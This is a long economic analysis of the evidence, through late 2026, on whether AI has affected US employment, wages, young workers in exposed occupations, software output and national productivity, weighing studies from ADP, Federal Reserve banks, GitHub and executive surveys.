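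About 6.9 million people were unemployed, and the participation rate was 61.8 percent (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026). If the missing million had all stayed in the labour force and been unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6 percent, which is still not unusual.

A single month's payroll figure is weak evidence of a turning point. Its margin of error is more than 100,000 jobs, and the November release cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. Payrolls grew by 885,000 in the year to October (BLS, *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026*, 2026), though later revisions cut that by about 78,000. November's largest loss was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where much of the work is physical. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the hiring slowdown to high interest rates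 and inflation.

Workers are also receiving a smaller share of the country's income. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year they fall below half since records began in 1929. Gross domestic income, which in principle equals GDP, is everything people and firms earn from production. This share excludes self-employed people's earnings, which is one reason it is below the 60 percent labour share in the earlier examples.

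Restrepo's model predicts that general AI would reduce the share of income that goes to workers' pay. But that share has drifted down since about 1970, long before today's chatbots. Some of the recent fall may also come from the profits of companies that sell chips and computing power. Those profits can grow without AI replacing workers.

None of these national figures can separate the effect of AI from that of other changes since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March, which discouraged firms from borrowing to expand. Immigration has since fallen, and many baby boomers have retired. If a bookkeeper retires and her employer does not replace her, payrolls fall by one and unemployment hardly changes, whether the employer gave her work to AI, could not afford a successor, or advertised the job and found nobody. The economist Carl Weinberg,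 whom Rainey quotes, thinks the main problem is a shortage of people to hire, and called the November report "awesomely strong".

Researchers therefore compare occupations. They call an occupation exposed if current AI can do or speed up many of its tasks. Accounting is exposed by this definition, but roofing is not. If employment in exposed occupations falls behind employment in other occupations, AI is one possible reason.

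### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could do or speed up each task.

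The first version reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The August 2026 revision replaces that figure with a simpler comparison. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

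The 19 percent compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it is not the share of young people who lost work. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second, exposed employment ends up 18 percent below other employment (90 against 110), yet everybody still has a job. In the ADP data, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2 percent. It grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent, so young workers did fall behind older workers, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

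Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), puts the lack of general job losses first in its title.

The employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed occupations comes from firms hiring fewer beginners, not from firms dismissing exposed workers at a faster rate. The rate at which workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much for young people in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed.

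The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its model, Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell most in occupations where people hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The link was weaker at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 50. Collaborative use had no such link among young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

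Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed fifth of occupations compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points lower |
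| All three | 8 points lower, not statistically significant |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the occupations they hurt most, such as construction, are rarely exposed to AI. Education explains up to half of it. This may be because the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller gap that remains after adjusting for education is a better estimate of AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect.

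The timing is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed, because desk jobs survived the pandemic better. Relative employment fell by the same 13 points by November 2022, and by another 17 by June 2026. The decline was therefore about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that if this were only the pandemic boom unwinding, the decline should have stopped once relative employment returned to its old level. That is a fair reply, but a decline that started two years before ChatGPT and did not speed up afterwards must have had some other cause at first, and that cause may still be operating.

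The ADP sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at over 20 points. The sources differ on education, health care and public administration, where the national survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which includes few very small businesses.

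### Evidence from other sources

Research from two Federal Reserve banks partly supports the ADP results. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Cleveland Fed, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They took longer to find new jobs but were not leaving jobs at a faster rate. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Dallas Fed, linked exposure to falling employment only for younger workers and concluded that AI had affected total unemployment only slightly.

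The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) groups new graduates by what they studied. Among those with the degrees most exposed to AI, the share who found work soon after graduating fell by 5 percentage points, and earnings fell by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Other studies find little or no effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate to study the summer of 2026, because this might be the first year with enough AI in workplaces to affect graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job added nearly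 2 percentage points to graduates' unemployment, but this broader measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

Yale's Budget Lab reported on 14 October 2026 that it had found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that shifts in the mix of occupations also had not clearly followed AI's arrival. If AI were forcing many people to change occupations, the mix should be changing unusually fast.

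Denmark allows a more direct test because Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined job records there with information on which employers had adopted AI. They found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen, similar to the fall in the United States, but they found no strong link between this fall and firms' own use of AI. Their earlier paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects of more than a percent or two.

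If AI were replacing beginners, the firms that use it should have cut hiring most, so the Danish result is probably the best single piece of evidence that AI did not cause the whole decline. But AI may still have contributed. A translation agency that doesn't use AI may stop hiring because it has lost customers to one that does. Firms may also avoid training beginners for work they expect AI to do in a few years.

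The findings on pay conflict as well. J. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed found in 2026 that employment had lagged in the most exposed industries but wages had not fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between exposed and other occupations, though their data leave out bonuses and shares. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo. In the occupations where people used Claude most, they found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower after 2023.

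Edlich and Slok put the loss at 28 billion dollars a year across 5.8 million workers, or about 4,800 dollars each. Some of their results are hard to believe, including a 24.3 percent decline for service workers in exposed occupations. Few service jobs involve much use of Claude, so that figure probably depends on a handful of occupations.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure exposure to AI. GPT-4's ratings estimate what AI could do in an occupation, records of conversations with Claude show what some people already use it for, and employer surveys measure whether a firm has adopted it. A tax office that bans chatbots would be highly exposed according to GPT-4's ratings but not exposed at all according to an employer survey. None of these measures is clearly right, because AI can affect a worker through what her employer does, what a competitor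 does, or what her employer expects to happen next year.

Exposed occupations also tend to require a degree, pay well and allow remote work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of beginners, perhaps because they are harder to train remotely. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data, AI exposure still mattered. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of higher graduate unemployment in 2026 in occupations suited to remote work.

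Researchers also disagree about which start date to use. A study that starts in November 2022 attributes to AI any change that began around then, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Few employers could have replaced anyone with the ChatGPT of early 2023. Fairlie and Wu avoid this problem by starting in 2026, but if firms had already cut hiring because of AI in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those years would miss some of the effect.

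Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed. She lowers employment among young programmers in the ADP data and graduates' earnings in the Census study, but does not raise the unemployment rate. The findings of *Graduating into Disruption* and of Fairlie and Wu could therefore both be right.

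People whom firms never hire are especially hard to count. Companies do not announce the jobs they decide not to advertise, so these people do not appear in layoff figures. New graduates are also mostly missing from unemployment insurance claims, because they usually have not worked long enough to qualify. Those who return to university or stop looking for work drop out of the unemployment rate.

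Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose a survey of 1,000 recent graduates finds that 6 percent are unemployed. The margin of error is about plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. If AI raised unemployment by 5 points among the fifth of graduates with the most exposed degrees and did not affect the rest, the overall rate would rise by 1 point, which a survey of that size would probably miss.

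Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of recent studies, concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Calling those claims premature is a little too strong, since several sources agree that young people in occupations exposed to AI have done worse than their peers. But the evidence on the cause does seem inconclusive. Economists mostly disagree about how much worse these young people have done and how much of the gap is due to AI.

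### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million total US layoffs in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

Subtracting one figure from the other does not show that AI has created more than 100,000 jobs, because the layoffs are a running total over three and a half years and the construction figure is the number of jobs at one time. Many of the people laid off have since found other work, and the construction figure depends on where Goldman draws the trend. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished. These jobs come from spending on AI and would exist for now even if AI turned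 out to be useless, so they are not evidence of whether it can do people's work.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. A chief executive who cuts 500 jobs may find it easier to blame AI than to admit that sales are falling or that the company hired too many people in 2021. A firm may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI causes the layoffs without doing anyone's work. Other firms may keep quiet about AI because they fear bad publicity or need their remaining staff to help introduce it. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Counts of announced layoffs don't include those effects.

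Workers report losing far more jobs to AI than Goldman estimates. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. With roughly 165 million people employed, that would be about 5 million people, or 24 times Goldman's count. About 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion.

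The 3 percent represents fewer than 40 respondents, and sampling error alone could put the true figure between 2 and 4 percent. Workers also often don't know why they lost a job, and their figure may be far too high. The employers' count probably understates the total, because many firms never give a public reason for a layoff.

The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), developed with the state's employment department, uses unemployment insurance claims to track layoffs without relying on company announcements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its findings as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. In the ADP data, the problem is in hiring instead. California has an unusually large technology industry, so it may be an early example of a wider pattern or an exception.

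### Waiting for a recession

Some economists expect firms to wait until the next recession to replace people with AI. Layoffs require severance pay and hurt morale, so a profitable firm may prefer to let its staff shrink as people leave. In a recession it has to cut jobs anyway.

Suppose a firm has 100 clerks and AI would let it manage with 90. While business is good and nobody leaves, it keeps all 100. Then a recession reduces its work by a tenth, so it needs only 81 clerks and lays off 19. When business recovers, it hires nine of them back. AI has permanently eliminated the other ten jobs, but at the time the recession seemed to have caused all 19 layoffs.

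History offers some support for the example. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that since the 1980s the United States had lost routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, mostly during recessions, and that those jobs did not return afterwards. Recent figures show few layoffs and little hiring, which fits the example's first stage. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in total unemployment. He thinks AI will bring painful changes to particular jobs, at irregular intervals over years or decades, but probably not lasting mass unemployment.

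But waiting makes sense only if the savings are modest. If a clerk costs $60,000 a year and an AI could do the whole job for $1,000, keeping ten clerks would cost the firm an extra $590,000 a year, and competitors that did not wait could undercut it. The prospect of a recession can therefore help explain why today's AI, which usually does part of a job, has caused few layoffs, but it is a poor reason to expect so few from cheap AI that could do entire jobs.

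### How large an effect could go unnoticed

The margins of error on the ADP estimates indicate how large an undetected effect could be. The table gives the 95 percent ranges implied by the study's standard errors, before any adjustment for education or other differences.

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 22 to 25 | 18 points lower | 25 to 11 lower |
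| 26 to 30 | 5 points lower | 11 lower to 2 higher |
| 31 to 34 | 1 point lower | 7 lower to 4 higher |
| 35 to 40 | No difference | 6 lower to 6 higher |
| 41 to 49 | 3 points higher | 3 lower to 9 higher |
| 50 and over | 1 point lower | 7 lower to 5 higher |

For workers over 30, the data are inconsistent with a relative fall in employment of 10 percent, but a fall of 3 or 4 percent could easily go undetected in most age groups. The finding of "no comparable gap" for experienced workers therefore does not rule out a smaller effect.

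The ADP figures also give a rough upper limit on how many jobs young workers have lost to AI. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, where employment growth was 21 points lower than in the rest. If AI caused the whole difference and none of them found other work, the loss would be at most 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2 percent of all jobs. The true loss is probably much smaller, since some of them found other work and AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

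An extra half a percentage point of national unemployment would be about 860,000 people. AI could have caused a rise of that size without anyone being able to prove it, because interest rates and immigration can change the unemployment rate by as much.

Displacement on the scale many people associate with general AI would be much harder to miss. If half of US workers have desk jobs and AI had left one in ten of them looking for work, they alone would number about 8 million, more than the total now unemployed. If they had all stopped looking instead, the participation rate would have fallen by almost 3 percentage points and the labour force by 8 million. The labour force actually shrank by 1 million over the past year. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, would be about twice as severe.

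## What has happened to output and productivity so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised estimate that Axios reported in November. That is strong but not unusual, since even a quarter at an annual rate of 5 percent would not count as a break in the trend under FAI's test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that nonfarm businesses produced 2.1 percent more per hour than a year earlier, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. The productivity figure measures growth over a full year, while the 4.3 percent figure is the quarter's growth of about 1 percent converted to an annual rate.

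Many programmers produce more than twice as much code with AI as they did before, but most of that gain does not show up in the national accounts.

### From writing code to software that people use

Programmers adopted AI early, and the websites where they store their code record their work in detail. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised trials with 4,867 developers. Those with access to an early AI tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26 percent more tasks than those without it.

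Current AI coding tools can write whole features by themselves. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied three generations of tools using the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in each developer's activity after starting to use a tool with the change for a similarly active developer a year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

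Programmers save a set of changes as a "commit". They then open a "pull request", which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main version of the program. A release is a finished version for users. The table gives the increase at each stage.

| What the researchers counted | Tools that suggest code | Agents that work alongside the programmer | All tools, including agents that work alone |
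|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 percent | 741 percent | About 1,600 percent |
| Files changed | 51 percent | 187 percent | 290 percent |
| Commits | 36 percent | 109 percent | 180 percent |
| Pull requests | 11 percent | 65 percent | 150 percent |
| Projects worked on | 14 percent | 26 percent | 50 percent |
| Releases | 10 percent | 20 percent | 30 percent |

The drop from 180 percent more commits to 30 percent more releases slightly overstates how much of the gain is lost, because agents that work alone can't publish a release and their effect on releases is counted as zero. But the researchers measured both stages for agents that work alongside the programmer, and about four-fifths of the gain is still lost between commits and releases.

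These figures average each person's percentage change, so occasional programmers count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but total commits rise by only 11 percent. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 62 percent among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217 percent among the least active.

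People might also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23 percent, far less than the AI agents did.

They attribute the shrinking gains to a bottleneck. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to publish. The model best fits the figures for tools that suggest code when the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. With the fitted values, even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did the same amount of work at the later stages. Agents have already raised releases by more than that, probably because they also help with the later stages.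 The model is highly simplified, but it suggests that further gains will depend on AI taking over more of the reviewing and publishing.

The gain shrinks again when measured by how much people use the new software. Developers added about 100,000 new apps to Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled over a similar period. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

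Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, according to Jones and Tonetti. If each release were as valuable as before, a 30 percent increase in releases would raise GDP by a one-time 0.6 percent. The gain would be smaller if people used no more software than before. This calculation leaves out programs that companies write for their own use, which could make other work more productive without appearing in an app store.

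### One company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without a spending limit. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

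It is unclear how much of this AI caused. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with their co-workers in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, in early 2026. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through automated reviews of everyone's code. He and colleagues therefore put AI's effect at between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Some of their other methods gave smaller estimates, and they regard the company as close to a best case.

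The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked only about one extra day a month. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer, or roughly $20 per pull request, which was still low compared with a salary.

The extra code strained the review process. The company's developers together opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. In response, the company gave much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But faults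 can take longer than a few months to appear, and He and colleagues had no data on whether the company's customers got better software or paid more for it.

This fits Catalini and colleagues' argument that people's time to check AI's work will become the scarce resource. It also shows how a firm can get around this limit by checking less or letting AI do the checking, a risk that a software company can take more easily than a hospital.

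The two studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. At He and colleagues' company, a developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with use. When better models came out, developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't, but few were working without AI by then, so the comparison is imprecise. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted the coding agent Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gains fell, levelled off and then rose sharply when a much better model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025.

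If the gains come from practice, slow learning can explain part of why AI has had little effect on the economy so far. If they come from better models, the earlier models were not good enough. Demirer and colleagues' evidence for better models seems stronger, because practice would not make thousands of people improve suddenly in the same month. Both explanations could be partly right, since people also have to learn what a new model can do.

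### What executives report

Most firms don't sell software, and their managers see much smaller gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at US firms for the Federal Reserve banks of Atlanta and Richmond, found that AI use was widespread but shallow. Executives said AI had made their firms more productive, and they expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from lower costs. But measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived. Executives expected little effect on total employment, with larger cuts at bigger firms and a shift from clerical to technical jobs.

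Another survey seems more negative. Between November 2025 and January 2026, research teams put the same questions to nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, including the United States. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that about 69 percent of the firms used AI. Yet 89 percent reported no effect on productivity, according to *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026) in the Richmond Fed's magazine. The two surveys may be consistent. If 89 firms in 100 gain nothing and the other 11 become 10 percent more productive, the average gain is about 1 percent.

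McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 percent of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The lack of change is more surprising than the figure, because AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. But profit is a poor measure of productivity. If every shirt factory buys the same machine and competition halves the price of shirts, the factories may earn no more than before, although they make twice as many shirts per hour. Larger gains at companies already in the 37 percent would not raise the share either.

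There are several reasons why managers might see gains that do not appear in a firm's results:

- Staff may not use the time they save for anything valuable. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume they do.
- AI may speed up only part of a process. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, gives the example of banks that use AI to review loan documents but leave the rest of the application process as it was. Mary Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, compares them to the factories that installed electric motors but kept their old layout.
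- AI costs money. Most firms in Baslandze and colleagues' survey rent it from suppliers. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and earns $1 million more from clients, it has added nothing to GDP itself. The extra output belongs to the AI supplier and the companies that supply it in turn.

Company leaders also increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). This is weak evidence of actual gains, because leaders have good reason to tell investors that their companies' spending on AI is paying off.

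Many firms have not started using AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, cites Census Bureau figures that about 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025. A year later the share was about a quarter.

### How data centres add to GDP

Building a data centre adds to GDP in the same way as building a hotel. The builders' work and the American-made equipment count as output even if no customer ever arrives. AI also adds to GDP when the people who use it produce more per hour, and only this higher productivity is evidence of what AI can do.

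The sums are large. Analysts expected big technology companies to spend at least $650 billion on AI in 2026, according to Wells. That equals about 2 percent of US GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad. Much of the rest goes on imported equipment, which matters because of how statisticians calculate GDP:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports because GDP is meant to include only what people produce inside the country. If a firm buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP does not change. The table shows a hypothetical building boom in which 60 percent of the spending goes to imports.

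| Year | Investment in data centres | Imported chips and servers | Addition to GDP | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | +$40 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $120 billion | $80 billion | +$40 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $120 billion | $80 billion | 0 |
| 4 | $50 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | −$60 billion |

Building data centres adds to GDP growth only while spending on them rises. Suppose spending rises for two years, stays level in the third and falls in the fourth. It adds to growth in the first two years, even if the AI turns out to be useless. It adds nothing in the third year and reduces growth in the fourth, even if customers are by then using all the data centres and becoming more productive.

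*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve guide to public data on AI, estimates the real contribution of AI investment to growth. It adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computer equipment. From the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, this spending added meaningfully to growth, but the amount varied a lot from quarter to quarter. When imports rose sharply, they offset much of the investment. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much of the equipment is imported, and it includes some ordinary software and office computers.

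Wells writes that AI investment accounted for nearly 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how much growth would have been lost without AI. Subtracting imported equipment makes the contribution smaller, and without AI some of the money and workers would have gone to other projects. Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues in *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy* (2025) that AI companies' demand for capital raises borrowing costs and so reduces investment in other industries.

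Part of the spending also goes on higher prices rather than more equipment, and paying more for the same equipment does not add to real GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that the boom has raised the prices of memory chips and other supplies for data centres. Software has become more expensive too, perhaps partly because it now includes AI. Together these increases raised overall inflation.

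### Whether AI has raised national productivity

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible (reported in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The US government had just cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy rate. More output from almost the same number of workers means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025 and concluded that the economy was entering the rising part of the J-curve.

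| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Average over the past decade, according to Brynjolfsson | 1.4 percent a year |
| 2025, Brynjolfsson's estimate in February 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| 2025, official figure in March 2026 | 2.2 percent |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 percent |
| The decade after 1995, for comparison | Close to 3 percent a year |

The official figure for 2025, which came out a few weeks later, was half a point lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. Productivity still grew faster than its average for the decade, but by 0.8 points instead of 1.3. Brynjolfsson had said that several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm a new trend. Since then, productivity growth has stayed above its old average, which supports the argument, but it has not risen further. If firms were only beginning to benefit from years of preparation, one would expect growth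 to be accelerating by now.

The revision to the jobs figures could add only about a quarter of a percentage point, at most, to that year's productivity growth, because 403,000 jobs is about 0.25 percent of the roughly 160 million on US payrolls.

Slow hiring does not show that AI was doing the work either. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes that the labour force had also hardly grown over the past year. Firms may have hired few people because few were available. A shortage of workers can raise average productivity without new technology. Suppose 90 people each produce $100 an hour and ten restaurant workers each produce $30. If two of the restaurant workers leave and are not replaced, average output per hour rises by 1.4 percent, although nobody has become more productive.

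Some economists sided with Brynjolfsson. In a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote that the newest national figures, after a large upward revision, were showing signs of gains from AI. But Slok saw no sign of AI in the macroeconomic data or in the profit margins of large companies other than the biggest technology firms.

Official figures can also fail to show an acceleration in productivity for years. Daly recalls that data published in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup, although firms were investing heavily in computers. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, distrusted the figures, and later revisions showed that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995. Future revisions could support Brynjolfsson in the same way, but they could equally lower the figure again.

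### The Federal Reserve staff review

Carollo and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 review that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears to be small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the rise comes from something that began before people used generative AI widely. They did most of the analysis for the review in June.

They also find that the effects on jobs appear small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence that AI has affected people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations. They expect most of the change still to come. AI use is growing fast among consumers and firms, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The companies that make AI models have grown so quickly that they now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

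Carollo and colleagues write that AI appears to be a general-purpose technology and will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They also note that AI already seems to be speeding up research. One of their examples is the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A new proof adds almost nothing to GDP, even if it is important to mathematics.

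The timing is a strong argument against AI having started the pickup, but a weaker one against AI having helped sustain it. Productivity growth could have risen in 2023 because firms had reorganised after the pandemic and stayed high in 2026 because of AI, but national figures cannot separate the two effects.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed paper, found that a few industries had produced most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, yet AI use explained little of the national pickup. Both can be true if the industries that use more AI were already growing faster before 2022. Suppose banks use a lot of AI, and their productivity grows by 3 percent a year both before and after 2022. Shops use little, and their productivity growth rises from zero to 1 percent a year. Banks still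 have faster growth, but the whole national acceleration comes from shops.

Soto and colleagues found much the same when they sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI. Productivity growth appeared to be higher in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services). But the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady, so the gap in growth did not seem to be widening.

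The information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, is the most likely exception. Since generative AI appeared, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Ma, similarly noted that the output of information and communication industries rose in late 2025 while their employment fell, and concluded that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth.

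Part of that gain may come from selling AI rather than using it. If a software company with 1,000 employees starts charging customers for an AI service and its income doubles, its output per hour may rise sharply even if the staff work just as before. The gain is real, because customers are paying for something they want, but it is evidence of demand for AI rather than of AI making the staff more productive. The sector is also small. If it makes up about a twentieth of the economy, its productivity growth has to rise by 5 percentage points to add a quarter of a point to national productivity growth.

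A rough calculation supports the Federal Reserve staff's view. If AI saves a quarter of the time on the tasks it is used for, workers would have to start using it for another 3.2 percent of all working hours in one year to raise national productivity by an extra 0.8 percent that year. Narayanan's slides put AI's total share of working hours at between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. AI could therefore explain all of the faster growth in 2025 only if its use had grown exceptionally fast and people had used all the time they saved productively. It could much more easily explain a few tenths of a point. Those figures predate the latest coding agents, which can save far more than a quarter of the time on some tasks, so the calculation may understate AI's contribution in 2026.

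### What the Federal Reserve's guide says to watch

Soto and colleagues group their indicators in the order in which they expect a general-purpose technology to affect them.

| Stage | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Abilities and costs | Length of the tasks AI can complete, cost of computing power, export prices of Korean memory chips |
| Investment and adoption | Technology companies' capital spending, data-centre construction, investment in computers, chip production, share of firms using AI |
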